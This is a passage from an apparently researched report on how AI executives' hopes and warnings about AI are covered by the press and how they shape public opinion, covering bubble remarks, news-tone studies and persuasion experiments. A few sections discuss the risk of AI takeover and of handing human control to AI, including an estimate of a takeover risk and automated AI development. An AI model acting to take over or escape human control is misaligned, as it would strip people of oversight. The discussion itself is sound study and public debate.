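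Pérez-Urbina chose the concept, the codes and the weights, and describes the paper as an argument against the doctrine. The sample leaves out Musk, the most-mentioned AI leader of early 2026, because he had published nothing long enough to include. The study is useful for showing how much executives differ, but Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that it can't show what they believe, since people write differently for different audiences.

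### Is it a bubble?

Company heads sound more alike when they discuss their own spending. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*, published in October 2026, gives dated and lightly edited remarks from interviews, panels, earnings calls and shareholder letters.

On 20 January, Nadella said that AI will not be a bubble if its benefits spread well beyond technology firms, and that a telltale sign of a bubble would be people talking only about those firms. He added that AI was already speeding up drug trials. On 9 April, Jassy asked whether AI is over-hyped, whether it is in a bubble, and whether the returns will be attractive. His answers, "at least for Amazon", were "no, no, and yes". On 1 September, Altman said that OpenAI would use all the computing power it planned to build "very profitably", but he saw "unsustainable silliness" among new data-centre firms that had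 neither the revenue nor a buyer for what they promised.

Jassy and Altman each expressed confidence in their own company, and Altman said the danger lay with other companies. Both know their own order books better than anyone else's, but they also have the most reason to sound confident about them. Failures at other companies may still hurt OpenAI. If weaker firms failed and lenders became more cautious, as in the crash that the Bank of England described, sound companies would also find it harder to borrow.

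Some remarks from late 2025 were more candid. Amodei said that every AI company, including his own, risked overextending itself. Zuckerberg compared AI with railways and internet cables, which proved valuable even though many of the companies that built them took on too much debt and went out of business. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, argued that society would gain from AI even if investors lost money. He cited the biotech bubble of the 1990s, which lost money for investors as a group but produced a couple of life-saving drugs.

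None of these people would profit from a crash, as a short seller like Michael Burry would.

### The November exchange over human control

In November 2026, three of the industry's leaders argued in public about whether people should, or could, stay in charge of AI.

Altman spoke first, on 18 November, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. He said he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

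Four days later, Wang posted an essay on X. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had produced the proof by guiding the company's model Claude. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes Wang as finding it hard to imagine people controlling unlimited *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote. He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

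On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that rivals were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic that people should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The article drew on unnamed sources and on Amodei's own interviews. In February, Amodei had told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in some life-critical cases. Mills also noted that Amodei wanted people to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions.

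Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said an AI system can design a cancer drug or drive a car from start to finish without governing anybody. He then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talked about human control without building anything very different.

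Altman, Wang and Amodei all say that people should keep authority over society's future. They differ over how people might lose it, as EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) points out. Altman worries that people will choose to give it up, and Wang that they will become unable to use it. Amodei is concerned with where to draw the line between tasks and political power.

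Amodei also denied something stronger than what Mills had attributed to his staff. The phrase "free will" was in the Axios headline, but the article described a view about "some decision-making power". Commentators disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that Amodei's essays and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders were evidence against his denial.

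The companies differ less in what they do than in what they say. In September, Piper (2026) wrote in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic both intended AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people reading the results. A company can easily support human control in general while automating AI development, the one process that Wang and Amodei both single out as dangerous.

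### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics on both the left and the right suspect that warnings of danger serve the people who give them. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls corporate fearmongering a distraction that helps companies get favourable regulation. *Anthropic Outlines the AI Legislation Needed for Government Capture* (Sundance, 2026), a post on a partisan conservative blog, accuses Amodei of building up fear so that the government can take control of AI.

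Geoff Mulgan, a former policy chief to the British prime minister Tony Blair, argues more carefully in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that AI leaders face a contradiction. To raise capital, they have to stress how powerful the technology is, but if it is even a fraction as powerful as they claim, private companies are unlikely to be best placed to guide it. Mulgan thinks the leaders escape this problem through distraction. They talk about human extinction, which draws journalists and politicians away from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright, and they call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. As evidence, Mulgan notes that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists.

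The contradiction exists even if the leaders are honest, because an executive who expects AI to transform the world still has to explain why a company should control it. Mulgan gives too little evidence for the claim of deliberate distraction. The number of lobbyists shows that companies want to influence laws, but not which laws they want or whether their warnings are meant to distract. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found evidence against part of this claim, although Mulgan is more worried about politicians and the media being distracted than the public.

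Optimism can serve a speaker's interests just as well. PPC Land, a marketing news site, found that Zuckerberg's August essay used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never the word "advertising", though Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter.

One reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that some people gave them before they had anything to sell. In 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer. So he did not invent the fear to promote ChatGPT. However, that fear was also part of the case for founding OpenAI, and people can choose when to mention even a long-held belief.

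Scientists outside the companies share some of the concern. Hinton quit his job at Google before warning about AI, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, was among those who called for safety research in 2015. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, described AI takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Christiano used to work at OpenAI, so Russell is a clearer example of an outside scientist. Their agreement makes it unlikely that marketing departments invented the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is, and LeCun, an equally eminent scientist, thinks others exaggerate it.

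Warnings can also harm the people who give them. After Wang's essay, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, argued that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they fear it feeds a backlash. These reactions make it less likely that the warnings are just advertising, since few companies would want legislators to call for a ban on their product.

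The milder rules that companies request are harder to interpret. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had so far supported measures such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports, and gathering data on AI's effects on jobs. He admitted these were not enough but said they had seemed to be all that was possible. That may be true, but a large American company could also accept all three without much difficulty.

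AI executives can sincerely hold beliefs that also benefit their companies, without anyone planning it. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to start AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund founders who believe this. Chief executives selected this way would sound just like people who exaggerate for money, even if they believed what they said.

Private conversations can help distinguish sincere warnings from exaggerated ones, because people who exaggerate in public have little reason to do so among colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Castro cites Axios's interviews with more than two dozen sources, who described employees at Anthropic and OpenAI questioning whether some internal models were safe to release. This is fairly good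 evidence that many staff are sincere, but weaker evidence about whether their bosses are.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve its security and its alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend), according to a company statement that Sundance quotes. The delay is a real sacrifice if rivals keep going, but a modest one because Anthropic can go on selling its existing models. Altman and Amodei have both backed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. That promise will mean more if the evaluators can publish findings that delay a profitable launch.

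Researchers could also compare what the same person tells investors and legislators, and check whether warnings cluster before funding rounds or votes. Examining lobbying records bill by bill would test Mulgan's claim most directly. Executives who request rules in speeches while their lobbyists oppose those rules are using the warnings strategically, even if they also believe them.

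## Does news coverage lean towards promise or danger?

Most people learn about the hopes and warnings of AI's leaders from news reports, and journalists decide how much of each to include. *Tone* means whether a report presents its subject positively, neutrally or negatively. Nielsen reads the research as showing that the tone of AI coverage is generally positive, even uncritical. Many people who build AI think the tone is unfair. Nielsen quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who once called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and recounts complaints about relentlessly negative stories on "killer robots".

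Broad surveys of the world's press mostly find that AI coverage emphasizes promise more than danger, but several closer studies of American newspapers find it cautious.

### The evidence for a positive lean

Nielsen draws on a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who looked at 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. Journalists tended to write about AI as a source of growth, savings and new products. The review came out in 2023, so most of the coverage in those studies must be older than ChatGPT.

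*The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 articles published since 2020 and also found a positive, business-minded press. However, coverage became more critical as the technology spread and its effects on jobs, privacy and fairness became clearer. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, British headlines focused more on possible dangers than on benefits. Spanish newspapers were also distrustful, but stories about a commercial product gave more room to industry's view. The two reviews probably share some studies, so their findings are not fully independent.

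CARMA rated 57% of the 2025 articles it studied as positive, and 69% of those about AI investment, even though talk of a bubble was growing that year. Optimism rose around model launches, conferences and big investment announcements, then faded. Companies choose the dates of many of these events. Stories about businesses adopting AI received nearly ten times as much attention as stories about disruption to their workforces, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, which summarises the same study. An average over all AI news therefore includes many reports of businesses adopting AI, which are seldom negative.

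### Is North America worried about AI, or just gloomier?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026), who study literature and culture at McGill University, compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They looked at the lesson of each story as well as its tone.

The researchers searched 12 news organisations for articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and 9 September 2024. A language model listed each article's three central topics, and the 8,924 articles with AI on that list became the main sample. The rest mentioned AI in passing or were false hits, such as stories about Air India, and the researchers randomly drew 1,000 of these per region as a comparison group of 4,000.

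Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then rated each article's tone, wrote its moral in one sentence and reduced the moral to a few keywords. Keywords such as "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed" were more typical of North American articles, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical elsewhere.

| Share of articles with a negative tone | About AI | Comparison articles |
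|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

AI stories in North America were more than twice as likely to be negative as those elsewhere. But comparison stories on other subjects there were even more negative.

The researchers then looked for cautionary lessons, meaning morals that contained at least one keyword such as "risk", "privacy" or "safety". North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to contain one. Among articles with the same tone, the gap was 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when the researchers left out each newspaper in turn. They conclude that much, but not all, of the caution about AI reflects a wider habit of negative storytelling.

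That adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. A story that warns about AI will often be rated negative because of the warning, so holding tone constant removes part of the difference that needs explaining. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their method can't establish causes. The comparison articles are a better test, but they all came from a search for AI, so they don't represent the rest of the newspaper. The tone questions printed in the paper are also about how a story presents AI, not how gloomy it is overall. If the models answered those questions for a court report that mentioned AI once, the 40.8% is a poor measure of general negativity.

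The same data also support the optimistic finding. The published coefficients imply that about 25% of North American AI stories were positive, against 52–58% in the other three regions, a range that includes CARMA's worldwide figure. Across all four regions, about 46% of AI stories were positive and about 20% were negative. Researchers could therefore describe the press as optimistic or cautious, depending on whether they pooled the regions or looked only at North America.

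### Three American newspapers and their sources

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied a smaller sample in more detail. Graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The researchers describe the tone as cautious. Few articles used grand language about a revolution, and more expressed disappointment, for instance that IBM's Watson had fallen far short of early promises. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

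Even so, benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. This lead came entirely from The Wall Street Journal, which published nearly half of the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% and 40%.

| Articles | Number | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
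| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| Quote only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quote invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quote no invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" people have a stake in the AI product under discussion. They include developers, sellers and university researchers describing systems they built themselves. Separating invested people from everyone else may be more useful than separating industry from academia, because a professor can be as attached to an invention as a company is. Articles that quoted researchers and engineers who worked outside companies still leaned towards benefits, by 43% to 34%.

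The sources quoted in a story are strongly linked to its tone, but the story's subject may determine both. A reporter covering a new product calls its maker, and a reporter investigating a wrongful arrest calls the victim's lawyer. Comparing articles about the same product, with and without outside sources, would better show whether the sources themselves affect tone.

### What counts as positive?

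Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) showed in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* how much the coding method matters. They analysed coverage between November 2020 and November 2022 from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of four countries (Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US), first by hand and then with software.

The human coders and the software both found that newspapers most often discussed AI in terms of progress. But the coders found mostly favourable positions on AI, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The researchers think this is because the software scored combinations of words without taking their context into account. For example, an article about AI that detects tumours early might repeat "cancer" and "death", so the software could score it as unfavourable even though the news is good.

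Newer language models handle context better, but their results differ. By Piper and Pearman's coefficients, GPT-4o found a cautionary lesson about 17 percentage points less often than Gemini did in the same articles, a slightly larger gap than the one between North America and the other regions. The regional comparison still holds because both models read every article, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

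A story can also be cautionary without being negative. In China, India and the Middle East, only about one AI story in seven was negative, yet the coefficients imply that 39–47% had a cautionary lesson. The list of cautionary keywords included "trust", "security" and "responsibility", so a positive story about a company's trustworthy new product could count as cautionary.

Findings can also depend on whether researchers label whole articles or individual statements. Vicsek and colleagues, who labelled whole articles, found that costs dominated in 63% of those that quoted officials or politicians. Zai and colleagues, who coded each speaker's position, found politicians among the most enthusiastic. The studies cover different countries, but a single article could fit both findings if, for example, it criticised a failed project and quoted a minister praising AI.

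The tone of coverage also varies by subject. Piper and Pearman found that North American stories about AI in politics, law, media and entertainment were the most negative, while those about healthcare, chips and finance were more positive. An investor who reads the business pages and an actor who reads the arts pages may therefore disagree about their newspaper's tone, even if each accurately describes the stories they read.

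The different periods these tone counts cover explain less of the variation between them than one might expect. CARMA's 2025 data are the most recent and among the most positive. Even so, Middle East AI News reports that critical stories became more common during the year, especially about the need for guardrails and an AI arms race. None of the counts covers the second half of 2026, when company heads argued over human control and the Bank of England strengthened its warnings.

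### Which dangers get covered, and where?

Two newspapers can be equally negative about AI and worry about different things. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 freely accessible English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 40% of them mentioned at least one harm from AI. A language model sorted these harms into seven categories, and the four most widely covered in most of the countries were:

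| Share of articles (%) | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

South African outlets put most stress on inequality and other social and economic harms, while British and Australian ones wrote slightly more about people misusing AI. Paywalls kept many articles out of the sample, so the figures describe free news better than they describe newspapers like The Wall Street Journal.

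The way a study groups risks affects how they rank. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted coverage from 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks ranked first, and existential and environmental risks ranked last. In the six-country study, environmental harm is in a leading category only because it is grouped with inequality and jobs.

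Other researchers have found a broad divide between richer and poorer countries. Sanguinetti summarises a comparison of 12 countries in which newspapers in the global north were more negative and wrote more about regulation, ethics and jobs, while those in the global south more often presented AI as a solution, for instance in health. Bárbara Mota also found sharply different narratives in 6,829 articles that 12 newspapers published between 2010 and 2024, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both* (2026). Southern newspapers placed more hope in AI as a way to develop faster and depend less on foreign technology.

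CARMA's regional results seem to contradict Piper and Pearman's, but the two may be compatible. CARMA reports that media in the Americas, Asia and the Middle East portray AI as transformational, and it describes Europe as more cautious. A transformation can be frightening, though, and the Americas include Brazil, where the public is among the most enthusiastic about AI.

Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets, compared with 36.7% from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets wrote more often about malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few busy websites could have influenced these figures.

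Despite the higher figure for discrimination, right-wing outlets had different concerns from left-wing ones. They complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial-recognition software had flagged as a carjacking suspect. On the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets concentrated on catastrophe and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable products with weak safeguards.

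### Industry-led coverage can still be critical

A reporter can quote only a product's makers and still write a critical article. Costs dominated in 38% of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, because reporters added their own criticism. The figure for The Wall Street Journal was 7%. Zai and colleagues' human coders attributed 62.6% of all the interpretations they found to journalists and 13.4% to business figures.

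Company heads can also be the source of the alarm. A news report based on Alexandr Wang's essay about superintelligence would count as industry-led and probably negative. In CARMA's 2025 data, the loss of human control became the leading reason for distrust cited in AI coverage, and Altman, Amodei and Wang all discuss that danger.

On average, though, chief executives make the coverage more positive. CARMA found that they were the most consistently positive commentators in 2025, while creators, campaign groups and unions were the most likely to be negative. Chief executives still generated the most positive coverage in the first half of 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive. If journalists quoted more of the people now missing from the debate, the coverage would probably become more negative, but whether it became more accurate would depend on what those people know.

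Critical coverage can suit the industry too. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found tension and uncertainty more than simple hype, including comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. But all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable. Magalhães argues that this served large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to how companies are introducing AI. This is an interpretation, not a measured effect on readers, but it shows a limit of counts of positive and negative articles, because coverage that stresses AI's dangers can still give the impression that nobody could choose to do without it.

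## Do prominent messages change what people believe about AI?

Counting articles can't show whether coverage changes what readers think. Comparing people who have heard a message with people who haven't is not much better, because people choose what they read. Someone who follows Sam Altman online probably already liked AI, and someone who buys a book about human extinction was probably already worried.

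Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of Altman's followers expect AI to improve their lives, against 40% of everyone else. That gap has two parts:

Observed gap = effect of the messages + gap that would have existed anyway

If 65% of the followers would have been hopeful without hearing from him, his messages account for only 5 of the 30 points. Nobody can observe that percentage, because the followers did hear from him. Researchers avoid this problem with *random assignment*, letting chance decide who sees a message. In a large sample, those who see it and those who don't will then be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

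Many of these experiments are also *preregistered*, meaning the researchers publicly committed to their hypotheses before collecting data. This makes it harder to test dozens of hypotheses and report only the impressive results.

### Warnings and promises

Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

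Headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, they rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Even people who had read only about catastrophe thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe. One result in the second experiment suggested that catastrophe headlines distract from present harms. They lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so the second result may have been chance.

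Longer messages seem to change people's views more. In an early American experiment with one-sentence messages, 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% after a positive sentence and 55% after a negative one. In May 2024, another team gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition. Everyone then rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.80. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article had no detectable effect on it.

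Those estimates may be somewhat too high. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. If the three groups started out the same size, about a third of the article readers dropped out or failed later checks. The patient readers who remained were probably easier to influence.

On subjects older than AI, news seems to change people's knowledge more than their opinions. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. More than 15,000 people were randomly assigned to see true or false news, presented either as ordinary news or as sponsored content, which outsiders pay to place. Whether the news was true or false had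 a large effect on participants' factual knowledge but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences. AI may be different, because many people have not yet settled their opinions about it.

Margalit and Raviv tested whether people's views on AI change with experience of the technology and with information about it. More than 1,500 workers received their tasks from either a human or an AI "boss". Working for the AI affected how well people did the job, but not their views on using AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change those views, even when it conflicted with the worker's own experience. This suggests that messages about AI could keep their influence as more people use it.

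### Does it matter who is speaking?

A warning from Geoffrey Hinton differs from a forecast by Altman in content and speaker. Researchers have to vary the two separately to find out which matters. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) presents the design of a preregistered experiment of this kind for a representative American survey, with messages about racial bias, the automation of jobs and the social effects of language models. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) applies the same approach to a single subject and measures the effect of each factor.

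Brodeur and his co-authors randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text arguing either that AI reduces energy use or that it consumes as much energy as whole nations. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the fifth group averaged 8.5.

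| Message | Change if from a scientist | Change if from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the negative message to the positive one changed the average rating by about 50 points, while switching the speaker changed it by about 2 points at most. The speaker detectably affected only one of the many outcomes, preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

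The effects were smaller on questions less closely related to the text. The negative message lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points. The positive message lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, though that could be due to chance. It raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, but the text was largely about saving energy in buildings. So a message can greatly change a belief about AI without much changing which policies people support.

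In this experiment, content mattered far more than the speaker. But neither speaker was famous, and the two were not very different, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings.

In an experiment on immigration, *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023), participants heard speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, or the same words recorded by an actor. The president's identity added to the effect of the words only when he took an unexpected position and the listener belonged to his own party. If the same is true of AI, a warning from Altman could move AI enthusiasts more than an identical warning from a lifelong critic. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same warning attributed to Altman, Hinton or an unknown engineer.

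Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, did half of such a test. They showed American voters real statements by five prominent people with the names removed:

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people | 44% |
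| Sam Altman | AI will bring huge gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser and AI investor | America must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Of the five, Sacks and Andreessen are the two Americans with the most to gain from fast development, and their statements were the least popular. But the statements differ in strength as well as subject, and few people would object to moral discernment. The survey also comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns to keep states free to regulate AI. Showing the names to a second group of voters would have revealed how much a speaker's fame raises or lowers support for a statement.

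Research on news outlets suggests that fame mostly helps a message get read. According to *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, people avoid outlets they haven't heard of, but once they read them, the articles change opinions about as much as those from established outlets. One reason is that people don't trust the familiar outlets very much. Anand and colleagues similarly found that news had only a modestly larger effect on knowledge than sponsored content did. If people respond to AI's leaders in the same way, an unknown researcher's main disadvantage is that few people hear the argument.

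Agreement among many speakers may also persuade people. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. Campaigners can't honestly claim a consensus on AI's most serious dangers while leading scientists such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about them.

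### Why haven't the warnings mobilised more people?

People can accept a warning and still do nothing about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied the opinions and willingness to act of 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They wanted to know why AI had not divided voters as immigration or trade had, even though many people expected it to destroy jobs.

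Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, he or she predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and could choose one of three real petitions on Change.org, or none.

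| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Among participants shown no statement, 64% wanted government intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. About 3% of all participants signed one on the website, and just over half of the signatures were for the balanced petition.

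The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views, since optimism mainly influenced pessimists and warnings about jobs mainly influenced optimists. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties looking for a divisive issue therefore have little to gain from AI, especially while nobody knows which voters will win or lose from it.

The politician in the experiment belonged to no party, which limits that conclusion. Voters often divide over an issue after rival leaders take opposite sides and their supporters follow them. The immigration experiment suggests that real leaders can move their supporters to new positions, so AI could still become divisive if rival leaders took opposite sides on it.

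*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues, by contrast, that the best-known warnings about AI prompted few people to look up the subject. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Newspapers reported it widely, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

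The paper offers three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. A parent, for example, can more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot than a machine taking over the world. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

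Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger rules, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They had little reason to want a message about extinction to fail, which makes the test result more believable. The search data are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many people would have searched for AI regulation without the 2023 statement, and a person can support a law without looking it up. The statement may also have influenced officials without mobilising voters.

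A small study at Harvard found contrary evidence. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument, followed by a conversation and audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies faced few obstacles.

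The researchers could match both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and the median answer only had to move up by one range. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

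The audience had chosen to attend, and already rated the danger far higher than AI researchers had in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, so some of the change might also have occurred after a talk on another subject, or because people wanted to please the speaker. Soares was also one of the researchers. Some interested listeners raised their estimates on the night, but the study doesn't show that the argument would have the same effect on people who would never have bought the book.

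### Getting people to talk about an issue

Researchers can learn little about agenda-setting from survey experiments, because the survey itself puts the issue in front of every participant. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White spent almost five years persuading 48 American news outlets, mostly small ones, to join an experiment. The outlets kept control of their articles but agreed to publish some of them at randomly chosen times.

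For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as jobs, climate or immigration. Two to five outlets then agreed on a narrower subject within it and prepared articles. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly assigned one as the treatment week. The outlets published and promoted their articles together that week and carried on as usual in the other.

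King and colleagues treated the entire country as the subject and compared whole weeks with each other. An ordinary experiment would not have worked, because anyone can read a published article or hear about it from a friend, which leaves no unexposed group to compare with its readers.

In the treatment weeks, Americans wrote 13,166 more Twitter posts about the broad policy area. That total equals 62.7% of an ordinary day's posts, or an average increase of about 9% a day over the week. This is a large increase for about three small outlets to produce. The effect was similar for men and women, for supporters of different parties and across regions.

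The 11 policy areas did not include AI, and more posts do not necessarily mean that more people care about an issue. But because the timing was random, the study is much better evidence than a match between headlines and public concerns. It also makes it plausible that AI companies influence what people discuss, because a new ChatGPT model or an Altman interview gets simultaneous coverage from far more than three outlets, many of them much larger. But a few small outlets that published together about artists or trade unions might also start a national discussion without quoting anybody famous.

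### One message and years of repetition

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after a single message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. The follow-up included only about a quarter of the original sample, so it could have missed a small lasting effect, but the larger immediate effects had evidently faded.

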